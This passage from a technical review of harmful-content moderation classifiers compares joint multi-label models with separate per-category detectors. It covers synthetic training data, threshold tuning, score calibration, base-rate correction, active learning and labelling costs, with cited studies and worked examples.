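| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped considerably with hate but barely with self-harm, and the score for graphic violence fell. Real texts from production brought larger gains in five of the six categories. Some of these texts were probably found through active learning, which means choosing the most useful texts to label.

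Much of the difficulty in detecting self-harm came from the mismatch between public data and real prompts. The team reduced this mismatch by training the encoder to make public and production texts hard to tell apart. With 100,000 unlabelled production texts and no synthetic examples, this training raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281.

Adding a large amount of unchecked synthetic text made the model worse. The team generated twice as many texts as were in their labelled training set and took each label from the prompt or its examples rather than from a reviewer. They suspect wrong labels do more damage when a large, carefully labelled dataset already exists.

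Generating toxic text has its own problems. *ToxiGAN* (2026) compared several methods on four datasets and found that text from models such as GPT-4o did not consistently help more than paraphrasing real examples or translating them into another language and back. Safety training may stop these models from writing truly toxic text. Karki and colleagues worked around this by asking a model for sentences with placeholders, which they then replaced with extremist terms. Guo and Chang saw no significant gain from 4,000 machine-translated examples in Hausa.

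Variety in generated text seems to matter. *PersonaHate* (2026) prompted models to write hate speech in the voices of many personas, which improved detection for groups that existing detectors often missed. The broad range of target groups, personas and text generators was important for the result.

Synthetic examples are easier to use with separate detectors, because each example needs only one label. A threat that an engineer generates may also be an insult, as 63% of the threats in the running example are. If such a text is marked "not an insult", a joint model is trained on a wrong label. To avoid this, the engineer would have to label every category or leave the unknown ones out of the loss.

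### The same remedies in both designs

In their study of emotions in app reviews, Motger and colleagues tried 28 combinations of remedies on both designs. The table shows macro-F1 for some of these combinations.

| Remedy | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 0.450 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.303 | 0.359 |
| Focal loss | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| Best undersampling of common emotions | 0.394 | 0.414 |
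| Best amount of synthetic text | 0.580 | 0.516 |
| Best combination | 0.591 | 0.530 |

Focal loss alone closed the gap between the designs, and with synthetic text the joint model outperformed the separate ones. Weighted cross-entropy hurt both designs. In the joint model, it raised the scores so much that most sentences received three labels, the maximum allowed.

Adding just 50 synthetic sentences per emotion raised the joint model's macro-F1 to 0.541. The best combination used 100 per emotion and a weighted loss. It raised F1 from zero to 0.41 for fear and 0.50 for anger, and no common emotion lost accuracy. To check the labels, three of the researchers judged 100 of the synthetic sentences without seeing the intended emotion, and their majority view matched 95% of the generator's labels.

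This result doesn't establish that joint models are better once imbalance is treated. The joint model used a larger encoder, and picking the best of 28 scores from the same test folds inflates the results for both designs. All nine separate detectors also trained on the same resampled or enlarged set of sentences, so the experiment didn't test their main advantage under imbalance, which is that each can have its own mix of training examples. The fear detector, for example, could have used all the synthetic fear sentences and only a few of those written for other emotions.

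## Choosing thresholds and combining the detectors' outputs

Both designs produce one score per category, so both allow a separate threshold for each category. The freedom to set thresholds separately is therefore no reason to train separate detectors. *On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification* (Lin and Lin, 2023) describes the same procedure for either design, which is to train the classifiers, separately or together, and then tune each category's threshold on held-out texts. Van Aken and colleagues did this with joint models.

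### Thresholds set by cost

Suppose that reviewing a flagged comment does 1 unit of harm, by taking up a moderator's time, and that missing a threat does 50. If a comment has probability p of being a threat, flagging it does 1 unit of harm and ignoring it does 50p on average. The system should flag the comment when p is at least 0.02.

If the system removes comments automatically and correct decisions carry no penalty, the threshold is instead C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the penalty for a wrong removal and C_FN is the penalty for a miss. If wrongly removing a comment is four times as bad as leaving a mild insult online, the insult threshold is 0.8.

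*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule for setting a threshold from costs and warns that all the costs must be measured from the same baseline. A moderator spends time on a flagged comment whether or not it is a threat, so the review cost must be included in both cases. Elkan also recommends training on the data as it is and then applying the cost threshold, instead of rebalancing the training data to make 0.5 the right threshold.

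These rules need *calibrated* scores: for example, about 70% of the texts scored 0.7 should belong to the category. Under these rules, the right threshold can be far from the default. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general language models and guard models (language models fine-tuned to judge whether messages break a safety policy) on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless texts and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 19% and missed 9%.

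If 3% of texts are harmful and a miss and a false alarm each carry a penalty of 1, these rates give an average penalty per text of 0.11 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen. A program that never flags anything would average only 0.03. If the penalty for a miss rises to 10, Qwen has the lowest average of the three, at 0.21, compared with 0.26 for OLMo and 0.30 for flagging nothing.

### Thresholds set by precision or recall

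Many operators can't quantify the harm of a missed threat, but they can set a minimum precision or recall. The engineer sorts held-out texts by score and picks the lowest threshold that still meets the required precision, or the highest that still meets the required recall. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) suggests using human moderators' precision as the minimum for automatic decisions, then maximising recall. A platform can also set two thresholds for one category, automatically removing comments that score above the higher one and sending those between the two to a moderator.

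If a threshold has to meet a precision requirement, the held-out texts used to choose it need to contain the harm category about as often as it occurs in real use, because the same threshold gives lower precision when the category is rarer.

Leaving a threshold at its default is risky. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detecting machine-generated text, found that neural detectors at common thresholds wrongly flagged at least 1% of human-written texts, and often more than 10%.

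### Thresholds that maximise F1

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The denominator equals the number of flagged texts plus the number of positives. Flagging one more text, with probability s of being positive, adds 2s to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. To maximize F1, an engineer can therefore flag texts in descending order of probability and stop when the next text's probability falls below half the F1 reached so far.

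Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, for calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it never exceeds 0.5. An insult detector with a best F1 of 0.8 needs a threshold of 0.4, and a threat detector with a best F1 of 0.3 needs 0.15.

Tuning for F1 therefore gives the weaker detector the lower threshold, however harmful its mistakes are. In the extreme case, if a detector gives every text the same score, F1 is highest when it flags everything. Lipton and colleagues ran into this problem when they assigned 26,853 subject tags to medical articles. With thresholds tuned for macro-F1, the system applied several very rare tags, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. The best F1 for "Platypus" was about 0.0005. A moderation system tuned this way could flag a large share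 of harmless comments for a rare harm that it can't detect.

Macro-F1 is easy to tune because it is an average of separate F1 scores. Changing the threat threshold affects only the threat term, so the engineer can tune one category at a time. Micro-F1 is a single fraction:

micro-F1 = 2·ΣTPₖ / Σ(flaggedₖ + positivesₖ)

Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all categories, so the best threshold for threats now depends on how many correct flags and false alarms the other categories contribute. With calibrated scores, the argument about adding one more flag applies to the pooled decisions, so every category should have the same threshold, half the best micro-F1. If the best micro-F1 is 0.8, the weak threat detector's threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.4.

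When scores aren't calibrated, the engineer can adjust the thresholds one at a time and repeat the cycle until micro-F1 stops improving. In *A Study on Threshold Selection for Multi-label Classification*, Fan and Lin found that repeating the cycle changed micro-F1 by less than half a per cent on each of ten datasets, so one pass is usually enough.

Tuning itself had a much larger effect. Fan and Lin trained a separate support vector machine for each label and compared the default threshold with ones tuned for macro-F1. Tuning raised macro-F1 on all ten datasets, by 0.05 to 0.14. Most of these gains exceed the median difference of 0.050 between separate and joint models in Motger and colleagues' experiment.

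The choice of measure also affected the results. On the yeast gene data, thresholds tuned for macro-F1 gave 3,026 correct labels and 2,446 false alarms, while thresholds tuned for micro-F1 gave 2,783 correct labels and 1,485 false alarms.

### Why 30 positives are too few

Suppose an engineer has 30 held-out threats and wants 90% recall, so they set the threshold just low enough to catch 27 of them. If they repeated this many times with new samples, the threshold's true recall would fall between 76% and 95% nine times out of ten. With 300 held-out threats, the range would shrink to about 87% to 92%. A joint model doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because examples of insults can't be used to determine where the threat threshold should be.

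Tuning a threshold for F1 can work very badly when a label has few positives. In one of Fan and Lin's datasets, a label had 28 positives among 5,000 training texts. They tuned its threshold by five-fold cross-validation, which leaves five or six positives in each held-out part. The resulting threshold flagged about 3,100 of 5,000 test texts, only 20 of them correctly.

Lin and Lin explain that this happens because F1 is zero whenever a threshold catches no positives, no matter how few false alarms it causes. If the only positives in the held-out part have low scores, a threshold that catches one of them but causes thousands of false alarms has an F1 slightly above zero. The tuning procedure therefore picks that threshold over a sensible one that catches none.

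The tuned threshold can also be far too high. If the top-scoring text happens to be a real threat, flagging that text alone may give the best F1 on the held-out set. Lipton and colleagues show that, for uninformative scores, this risk does not shrink until the sample is larger than (1 − b)/b², where b is the base rate. If 0.3% of comments are threats, that is about 110,000 comments.

One safeguard is to set a minimum F1, such as 0.1. If tuning can't reach it, the engineer sets the threshold to the highest held-out score. For the label with 28 positives, this safeguard removed all the false alarms but also missed all 27 positives in the test set. Lin and Lin tune on a smoothed version of F1, which consistently beat the older safeguard in their tests. For a rare and serious harm, a threshold that weighs the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms is probably safer than either, if the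 engineer can calibrate the scores.

### Why scores from different detectors are not comparable

A comment that scores 0.9 for threat and 0.8 for insult can still be more likely to be an insult. The two detectors may have trained on different mixes of examples, with different loss functions or for different lengths of time. Each of these differences can change a detector's scores without changing how well it ranks texts.

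Confidence can vary widely between models that do the same job. Hu found that all six general language models were overconfident and corrected them with *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw score z by a constant T fitted on held-out texts. The best T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a confidence score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

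Temperature scaling never changes how a single detector ranks texts, but it can change which detector gives the highest score for a given text. With the same two values of T, a score of 0.95 from the more overconfident detector becomes 0.58, and a score of 0.90 from the other becomes 0.69.

A well-calibrated model can still be a poor detector. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but it missed more than half of the harmful texts. The best way to correct calibration can also vary with the task. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that temperature scaling worked better for judging a chatbot's replies, while estimating the model's bias from a blank input and removing it usually worked better for users' prompts.

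A joint model's scores are more likely to be comparable across categories, since all its heads train on the same texts for the same time. But if the loss gives positives a much larger weight for threats than for insults, the threat scores will be more inflated. Son and colleagues note that a score of 0.42 may be high enough for one category and too low for another, and their method accepts scores from either design.

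### Correcting scores for the base rate

When only the base rate differs between training and traffic, an exact correction exists. Let p′ be the detector's score, π′ the base rate in training and π the base rate in traffic. The *logit* of a probability is ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of its odds. The corrected probability p satisfies

logit(p) = logit(p′) + logit(π) − logit(π′)

This follows from Bayes' rule, under which the odds that a text is a threat equal the base-rate odds times a factor that depends only on the text. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. If the detector was trained on balanced data, the base-rate odds were 1, so the factor is also 9. At a base rate of 0.3%, the odds are 9 × 0.003/0.997, or 0.027, so the comment has a 2.6% chance of being a threat.

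| Category | Base rate | Meaning of a score of 0.9 | Meaning of a score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Wikipedia | 9.58% | 49% | 91% |
| Insult, Wikipedia | 4.94% | 32% | 84% |
| Threat, Wikipedia | 0.30% | 2.6% | 23% |
| Self-harm, OpenAI prompts | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

All four rows assume a detector that was perfectly calibrated on balanced training data. The correction adds the same constant to every raw score in a category, so it doesn't change their ranking. An engineer who tunes the threshold directly on representative texts doesn't need the correction. It matters when a rule takes into account how bad each type of error is, or when it compares or combines scores from different categories.

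The engineer needs to know the base rate in traffic. A random sample of 10,000 comments would contain about 30 threats, so the estimate could easily be 0.2% or 0.4%. The corrected probability would then be 1.8% or 3.5%. Base rates also change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when the same symptoms should lead to a higher probability of that disease. Similarly, the same score for identity hate might indicate a higher probability of it after a terrorist attack.

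Elkan proved an equivalent formula and stated its main assumption, that the mix of texts within each class stays the same. Randomly dropping negatives or repeating positives satisfies this assumption, but keeping mainly the offensive negatives violates it because the training negatives then no longer resemble ordinary harmless comments.

Synthetic examples also violate the assumption. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested the formula after SMOTE, a method that creates new positives by interpolating between real ones. On average over five datasets, the formula did not reduce the calibration error, which was 0.090 before and 0.096 after. *Isotonic regression*, which fits a non-decreasing curve to held-out scores, reduced it to 0.026. Liu used tabular data and decision-tree models, but threats written by a language model could cause the same problem.

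*Platt scaling* is a more flexible correction that fits two numbers, a and b, in p = sigmoid(az + b). Temperature scaling adjusts only a, and the base-rate correction adjusts only b. Platt scaling can therefore fix both overconfidence and a wrong base rate, but it needs held-out texts that resemble real traffic.

Separate detectors have an advantage if the engineer repeats examples of rare categories, because the formula can fully undo the effect on their scores but not on a joint model's. In the earlier example, repeating threats raised an ambiguous comment's insult score from 0.6 to 0.94, and correcting for the new base rate of insults lowers it only to 0.90. If the engineer instead weights the threat term in the loss, subtracting the logarithm of the weight from the raw threat score undoes the inflation.

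### False alarms when any category is enough

Many systems hide or review a text if its score exceeds the threshold in any category, so the combined false alarm rate can be higher than that of any single detector. Suppose ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given harmless text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The combined rate would be 1% if all ten wrongly flagged the same texts, and 10% if no two flagged the same one.

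The combined false-alarm rate can determine whether the system is usable. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 texts are harmful and the system catches 900 of them. With a combined false-alarm rate of 9.6%, it also flags about 9,500 harmless texts, and precision is 9%. With a rate of 1%, it flags 990 harmless texts, and precision is 48%. An engineer who wants a combined rate of at most 1% can limit each of the ten detectors to 0.1%. This guarantees the combined limit however the detectors' errors overlap, but it lowers recall.

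A joint model's errors might overlap more than those of separate detectors because its heads use the same features. If those features make a quotation look like an attack, the scores for insult, threat and hate may all rise. This overlap would reduce the number of harmless texts flagged, but a harmful text missed in one category could also be more likely to be missed in the others. Separate detectors trained on the same comments would share many mistakes too, since they can all learn to rely on the same swear words.

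No published measurement seems to settle this for harmful text. Studies of the two designs normally report errors for each category but not how often those errors occur on the same text. One could test this by setting every detector's false-alarm rate to 1%, running both designs on the same harmless texts, and counting the texts that each design flags at least once. Wikipedia comments labeled harmful have an average of 2.2 labels. If false alarms overlapped as much as these labels do, six detectors with 1% rates would wrongly flag roughly 2.8% of harmless texts, about half the 5.9% expected from independent errors.

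### OR rules, maximum scores and trained combiners

The *OR rule* flags a text if any score exceeds its category's threshold. It is easy to explain and shows which category caused the flag. The *maximum rule* takes the highest score and compares it with one threshold. This is the same as an OR rule with equal thresholds, so it works badly when the scores aren't comparable. With uncorrected scores from balanced detectors, a comment with a 2.6% chance of being a threat would get the same score as one with a 32% chance of being an insult.

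Even when the scores are calibrated, their maximum can be well below the probability that the text contains at least one harm. In the earlier case of three mutually exclusive harms with probabilities of 0.3 each, the maximum is 0.3 but the true probability is 0.9. Treating the harms as independent gives 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, which is closer but still too low.

When each threshold is set separately, an OR rule can have lower precision than the detectors it combines. Suppose two detectors each flag 100 texts with 90% precision. If they find the same 90 harmful texts but their 10 false positives are different, together they flag 110 texts, and precision falls to 82%. So if a precision requirement applies to the final decision, the thresholds have to be tuned together.

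Son and colleagues developed a method for this. Their rules can also include AND, as in a policy for a children's platform that removes an image if it shows a child and either a weapon or violence. The method works as follows:

1. Replace each score with its rank among the held-out items, so that all categories use the same scale.
2. Turn the rule into arithmetic. "A and B" becomes A·B, and "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B).
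3. Adjust all the thresholds by gradient descent to increase recall, with a penalty if precision falls below the target. A threshold is a sudden step with no useful gradient, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place.

The search takes a few seconds, and Son and colleagues report that it outperformed both existing methods and rules designed by moderation experts. When the policy changes, the platform can rewrite the rule and find new thresholds without retraining the detectors, though it still needs some items labelled under the new policy.

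A *trained combiner* learns the final decision from all the category scores, for example by logistic regression. It can correct for scores that aren't comparable and learn that three moderate scores are worse than one. But it needs enough labelled examples of the final decision, and its decisions are harder to explain to a user who appeals. The gain may be tiny, as it was when Gunasekara and Nejadgholi tried stacking.

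### A combiner for each category or one for all

Vassilev, Jin and Hasan (2023) tried both designs when combining models' outputs in *Meta Learning with Language Models*. They used the Contextual Abuse Dataset, in which about 80% of entries are neutral. The other categories in their experiment are abuse directed at an identity, an affiliation or a person, and "counter speech", which challenges abuse. They fine-tuned five language models, including BERT and XLNet, each of which gave a probability for every category.

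In one version, each category had its own combiner, a tiny neural network that weighed the five models' probabilities for that category. In the other, a single combiner received all the probabilities and produced all five outputs. The two versions performed about equally well, though the paper gives no figures. The team chose separate combiners because they were simpler and suited tuning a threshold for each category.

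They attribute the result to the data. Only 1.94% of training entries have more than one primary category, so a combiner has little to learn from how categories occur together. The result may not hold for the Wikipedia comments, where overlap is common. It is also weak evidence about separate encoders, because each of the five underlying models scored all the categories, and binary relevance applied only to the combiners and thresholds.

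The thresholds made a clearer difference. The team tuned each threshold for F1 on the development set. The table shows F1 on the test set, averaged over 32 combinations of training runs.

| Category | Test entries | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4,342 | 0.913 | 0.914 |
| Identity-directed abuse | 513 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Affiliation-directed abuse | 243 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
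| Person-directed abuse | 237 | 0.403 | 0.441 |
| Counter speech | 66 | 0.000 | 0.050 |
| Macro-F1 | | 0.439 | 0.467 |

The lower thresholds found more abuse but caused more false alarms, which reduced accuracy from 0.821 to 0.780. For identity-directed abuse, recall rose from 34% to 48% and precision fell from 68% to 50%. Even the lower thresholds found only about three of the 66 counter speech entries.

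Combining the models did not by itself improve macro-F1, since the best single model already scored 0.441. Vassilev and colleagues don't report that model's score with tuned thresholds, so the model might have come close to 0.467 without a combiner.

They also trained a yes/no version and tested it on a separate set of sentences. About 20% of the training entries were hateful, compared with 69% of the new sentences. The threshold tuned on the original data raised accuracy on the new set from 0.717 to 0.741, while macro-F1 barely changed, from 0.688 to 0.690. The base-rate formula may explain why a lower threshold would help. If the scores were calibrated and the datasets differed only in how common hate was, a score of 0.10 would mean a 50% chance of hate in the new set. The same lowered threshold would be a mistake on a platform where hate is rarer than in the training data.

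## The cost of labelled data

Training a detector, setting its threshold and estimating its base rate all require labelled texts. A joint model ideally needs every text labelled for every category, whereas each separate detector can learn from different texts, labelled only for its own category.

### One pass or eight

Suppose an annotator takes 10 seconds to read a text and 2 seconds to decide whether it belongs to a category. Marking eight categories in one pass takes 10 + 8 × 2 = 26 seconds. If eight separate projects each label the same text for one category, the total is 8 × (10 + 2) = 96 seconds. The gap is wider for longer texts. A conversation that takes a minute to read would take 76 seconds to label in one pass and 496 seconds across eight projects.

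These times are assumptions, but they look reasonable for short comments. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid six people to answer two yes/no questions about each of several thousand German TikTok comments. The formula gives 14 seconds per comment for this task. The paid hours work out to 18 seconds per comment in a pilot and just under 10 in the main round.

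An annotator who has to look for eight things at once may miss some of them. *Much Ado About Time* (2016) studied this problem with videos. Accuracy fell as the number of questions per video rose, but asking many questions at once was still the best use of the annotators' time.

Developers can use text labelled for every harm category to train either separate detectors or one multi-label model. *LionGuard* (2024), a moderation system for Singapore, has seven categories that can overlap, and its developers trained a separate classifier for each.

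If all the detectors will learn from the same texts, it makes sense to label each text for every category in one pass. But a shared set of texts is usually unsuitable for rare categories because it contains too few examples of them.

### How many examples a category needs

Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers on growing portions of the 16,225 harmful Wikipedia comments. With their best network, F1 rose steeply up to about a quarter of the data. For the three large categories, it began to flatten at about 80% of the data. As a rule of thumb, they conclude from these curves that a category needs about 400 examples for a reliable estimate of performance and about 7,000 to get the most out of a classifier. For severe toxicity, identity hate and threats, which had 1,595, 1,405 and 478 examples, F1 was still rising when all the data had been used.

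These numbers are rough. The 7,000 is about 80% of the obscene comments, which the paper calls the smallest of the three large categories, but the insult category is smaller, and 80% of it is about 6,300. Factors other than the number of examples also matter. The network's F1 was 0.70 for threats but 0.63 for severe toxicity, which had more than three times as many examples. A pretrained encoder would probably need fewer examples than this network, which learned its word vectors from scratch, but a detector that also has to handle harmless comments would probably need more.

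At the Wikipedia base rate, finding 400 threats would mean labelling about 130,000 random comments. Finding 7,000 would take 2.3 million.

### Finding rare texts with active learning

Markov and colleagues used active learning to choose which texts to label next. They took some at random, some that the current model scored above a threshold for a category, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

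To test this, they started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds. In each round they trained a model, used it to score 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic, and picked about 2,000 of them for labelling. In a second run, they picked the texts at random. The last two columns below are calculated from the shares the team reports.

| Category | Share of random texts | Share with active learning | Random texts per 1,000 positives | Chosen texts per 1,000 positives |
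|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 67,000 | 3,900 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 182,000 | 15,600 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 208,000 | 10,100 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 400,000 | 23,400 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 417,000 | 41,300 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 588,000 | 32,400 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 1.1 million | 54,100 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 3.3 million | 149,000 |

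Active learning raised every category's share at least tenfold, and in all eight categories the resulting models improved more than models trained on randomly chosen texts. The increase in share for hateful threats is very uncertain because the random sample probably contained only about two of them. At the 0.017% rate found in the team's other sample, finding 1,000 positive examples would require labelling about 5.9 million randomly chosen texts.

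The method still requires searching the traffic, but the model now does most of the searching. At the ratio in this experiment, choosing 149,000 texts would mean scoring about 37 million. The method also requires a model that already detects some examples of the category. If the model scores a kind of threat near zero, examples of it can enter the training data only through the random part of the sample.

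Active learning adds little when an earlier filter has already removed most of the irrelevant text. Hakimi and colleagues used a language model to reduce 277,902 TikTok comments to the 25,974 that concerned immigration, roughly a fifth of which were hostile to immigrants. None of the four active-learning strategies they tried reliably beat random selection from those comments.

### Why separate samples can cost less

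The 149,000 texts that yield 1,000 hateful threats would also include about 38,000 texts with sexual content, far more than that category needs. An engineer could instead choose a separate sample for each category and stop labelling when it has enough positives. If 5% of the texts chosen for a category belong to it, 20,000 texts give 1,000 positives, and eight categories need 160,000 texts. The table applies the assumed labelling times to this plan and the alternatives.

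| Plan for 1,000 positives in each category | Texts | Seconds per text | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample, all eight labels | 3.3 million | 26 | 24,000 |
| One active-learning sample, all eight labels | 149,000 | 26 | 1,080 |
| Eight chosen samples, all eight labels | 160,000 | 26 | 1,160 |
| Eight chosen samples, one label each | 160,000 | 12 | 530 |

The eight samples share few texts, so the figure of 96 seconds no longer applies. Annotators read each text once, however many questions they answer about it. Asking only about the category for which the text was sampled roughly halves the work, because it saves the 14 seconds needed for the other seven answers, which are mostly "no".

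The cheapest plan labels each text for only one of the eight harm categories. Separate detectors can be trained on this data as it is, but training a multi-label model requires some way to handle the missing labels.

### Treating unmarked labels as negatives

The simplest way to handle missing labels is to treat each one as a "no". Suppose people checked a share c of the texts for threats and the engineer counts the rest as negative. The ideal score for a text with a true probability q of being a threat is then c·q. With eight equal-sized samples drawn from similar traffic, c is 1/8, so even an unmistakable threat would score only 0.125.

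If c were the same for every kind of text, the ranking would stay the same and a lower threshold would solve the problem. But c varies because samples chosen for different harms contain different kinds of text. Many texts in the threat sample will also be insults, as with synthetic threats. If nobody marked them as insults, the joint model may learn that threatening language makes an insult less likely.

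*Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) measured how much such false negatives harm image recognition by hiding most of the labels in fully labelled datasets during training. The table gives the results on COCO, a dataset of photographs with 80 categories. The scores are mean average precision in per cent, which is AUPRC averaged over the categories.

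| Labels used for each training image | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| One positive and all true negatives | 67.0 | 70.5 |
| One positive, everything else counted as negative | 62.3 | 64.1 |
| One positive and one negative, everything else ignored | 60.8 | 59.7 |

The second and third rows differ only in the false negatives, which lowered the score by 4.7 points with a frozen encoder and 6.4 with a fine-tuned one. Yet an average image has about three labels, so no more than about two of its 79 assumed negatives were wrong. Cole and colleagues suggest that false negatives do more damage when they can corrupt the encoder, which all the categories in a joint model share.

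### The masked loss

A joint model can instead skip the labels that nobody checked:

L = −Σₖ mₖ·[yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

The mask mₖ is 1 if someone decided whether the text belongs to category k, and 0 otherwise. If the only known label is "threat: yes", the loss contains only the threat term. The insult head receives no gradient from this text, but the encoder still learns from it. A joint model can therefore train on the eight partly labelled samples in the cheapest plan.

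The masked loss needs both positives and negatives in every category. If annotators record only the harms they notice, the model can minimise the loss by giving every text a score of 1 in every category. Masking also discards information, because most unmarked labels in a rare category really are negative. In the last row of the table, where each image had only two usable labels, masking gave a worse result than counting unmarked labels as negatives.

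*Multi-label Classification with Partial Annotations using Class-aware Selective Loss* (Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise, also for images. The method decides how to treat an unmarked label based on how common the category is and how likely the label is for that image, and it gives confirmed labels more weight. In moderation, the loss could treat an unmarked threat label as a weak negative on a message about gardening, but would ignore it on a message that an earlier model scored as a likely threat.

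Masking can't fix differences between datasets. If the threat sample comes from a gaming forum and the insult sample from Twitter, the insult head never learns from gaming messages. A separate insult detector would have the same problem.

Definitions differ between datasets too, which limits the savings from using public ones. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI compared their model with Perspective, Jigsaw's moderation service. Their model did better on OpenAI's test set in all four categories that both systems covered. Perspective did better in four of the five Wikipedia categories tested, including threats, even though OpenAI had trained its model on half of the Wikipedia training data. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a later version of the Singapore system, left out some public datasets because adding them lowered F1 for the safe/unsafe decision by as much as 30%.

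### LEPL-MLL: one label per training text

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied partial labelling to toxicity in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*. They re-annotated three public datasets, two of users' prompts and one of language models' replies, using 14 harm categories and "none of the above". For each of the 88,762 training texts, an annotator marked only the most salient category. For the validation and test texts, ten annotators marked every category that applied, and the majority decided. The paper gives the number of these texts as 15,063 in one place and 10,000 in another.

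With the assumed times, marking one category instead of 15 cuts labelling time by 70%, from 40 seconds to 12. The real reduction is probably smaller, because finding the most salient of 15 categories takes longer than answering one yes/no question.

The team's method, LEPL-MLL, fills the gaps with *pseudo-labels*, which are estimated labels that training then treats as real. It has three steps:

1. Estimate a score for every category on every training text, encouraging texts with similar content to have similar scores.
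2. In each category, mark the highest-scoring texts as positive, in the same proportion as in the validation set. If 5% of validation texts involve fraud, the top 5% of training texts become positives for fraud.
3. Train a classifier on these labels, using a network that also takes into account how often categories occur together in the validation set.

The paper claims to prove that, on its datasets, pseudo-labels work better than single labels with all others treated as negative. The proof starts from an earlier bound on how many training texts are enough to reach a given error. That bound grows with the highest probability that any label is wrong. The proof assumes this probability is no higher for pseudo-labels than for the single-label method. So the theorem shows, at most, that more reliable labels have a better guarantee. It doesn't show that LEPL-MLL's labels are more reliable, and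 a better guarantee doesn't ensure a lower error in practice.

The experiments are better evidence. The table shows mean average precision with RoBERTa as the encoder. SLDRO, the strongest of the other methods here, trains on annotators' averaged scores.

| Method | Prompts (Q-A-MLL) | Prompts (H-X-MLL) | Replies (R-A-MLL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.238 | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| SLDRO | 0.445 | 0.168 | 0.298 |
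| LEPL-MLL | 0.503 | 0.206 | 0.306 |

LEPL-MLL had the best score in eight of nine comparisons across three encoders and three datasets. Each of its components helped a little. On the first dataset, the score rose from 0.437 to 0.463 with the first component, 0.483 with the second and 0.503 with the third. All these results come from single runs.

Kou and colleagues also report that LEPL-MLL far outperformed GPT-4o, which scored about 0.30 on the first dataset. But the comparison put the language models at a disadvantage, because average precision measures ranking and the researchers had converted those models' answers into yes/no labels.

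The team did not train a model on complete labels for the same texts, so we can't tell how much accuracy they lost by using the cheaper labels. That comparison would be the most useful one for someone planning a labelling budget. The method also needs some fully labelled texts, because it takes the category frequencies and overlaps from the validation set.

### Trained annotators and adjudication

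The assumed 26 seconds cover one person's first judgment, and careful projects take much more time. In *It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills and colleagues, 2022), ten students labelled 40,136 American and British tweets about immigration for profanity, insults, outrage, character assassination, discrimination and hostility. The students trained until their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, had been at least 0.68 for two weeks in a row. (Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) The team then rechecked agreement every month.

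The students labelled tweets individually, then met under expert supervision to settle every disagreement. In some meetings they agreed on a label that none of them had originally chosen, which a majority vote could not have produced. The best joint model trained on these labels had a macro-F1 of 0.77.

Even this dataset was too small for the rarest harms. Although the team used Perspective to pick likely toxic tweets for about 60% of the sample, they found too few examples of hateful speech, dehumanisation, serious personal threats or threats to democracy to train on each category separately, so they merged the four into "hostility". A platform that needs a threat detector would have to collect a separate sample of threats.

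Auditors also have to check the annotators' work category by category. Markov and colleagues found overall agreement between annotators and auditors uninformative, because nearly every answer is "no". For each category, their auditors instead reviewed ten texts that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the model scored above 0.5. This showed which categories the annotators needed more training on.

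The team also looked for labelling errors by splitting the training data in two, training a model on each half, and using each model to score the other half. They checked some of the texts where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the checked labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed texts.

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) used human annotators only when AI models disagreed on a label. Their benchmark, GuardZoo, contains 32,460 samples from nine safety datasets, relabelled with 15 unsafe categories. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each labelled every sample. The team accepted a label if all three models agreed on whether the sample was safe and on the exact categories. This settled 20,133 samples, or 62%, and human annotators labelled the other 12,327. The annotators had passed a qualifying exam,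 and the team checked a random selection of their work every day.

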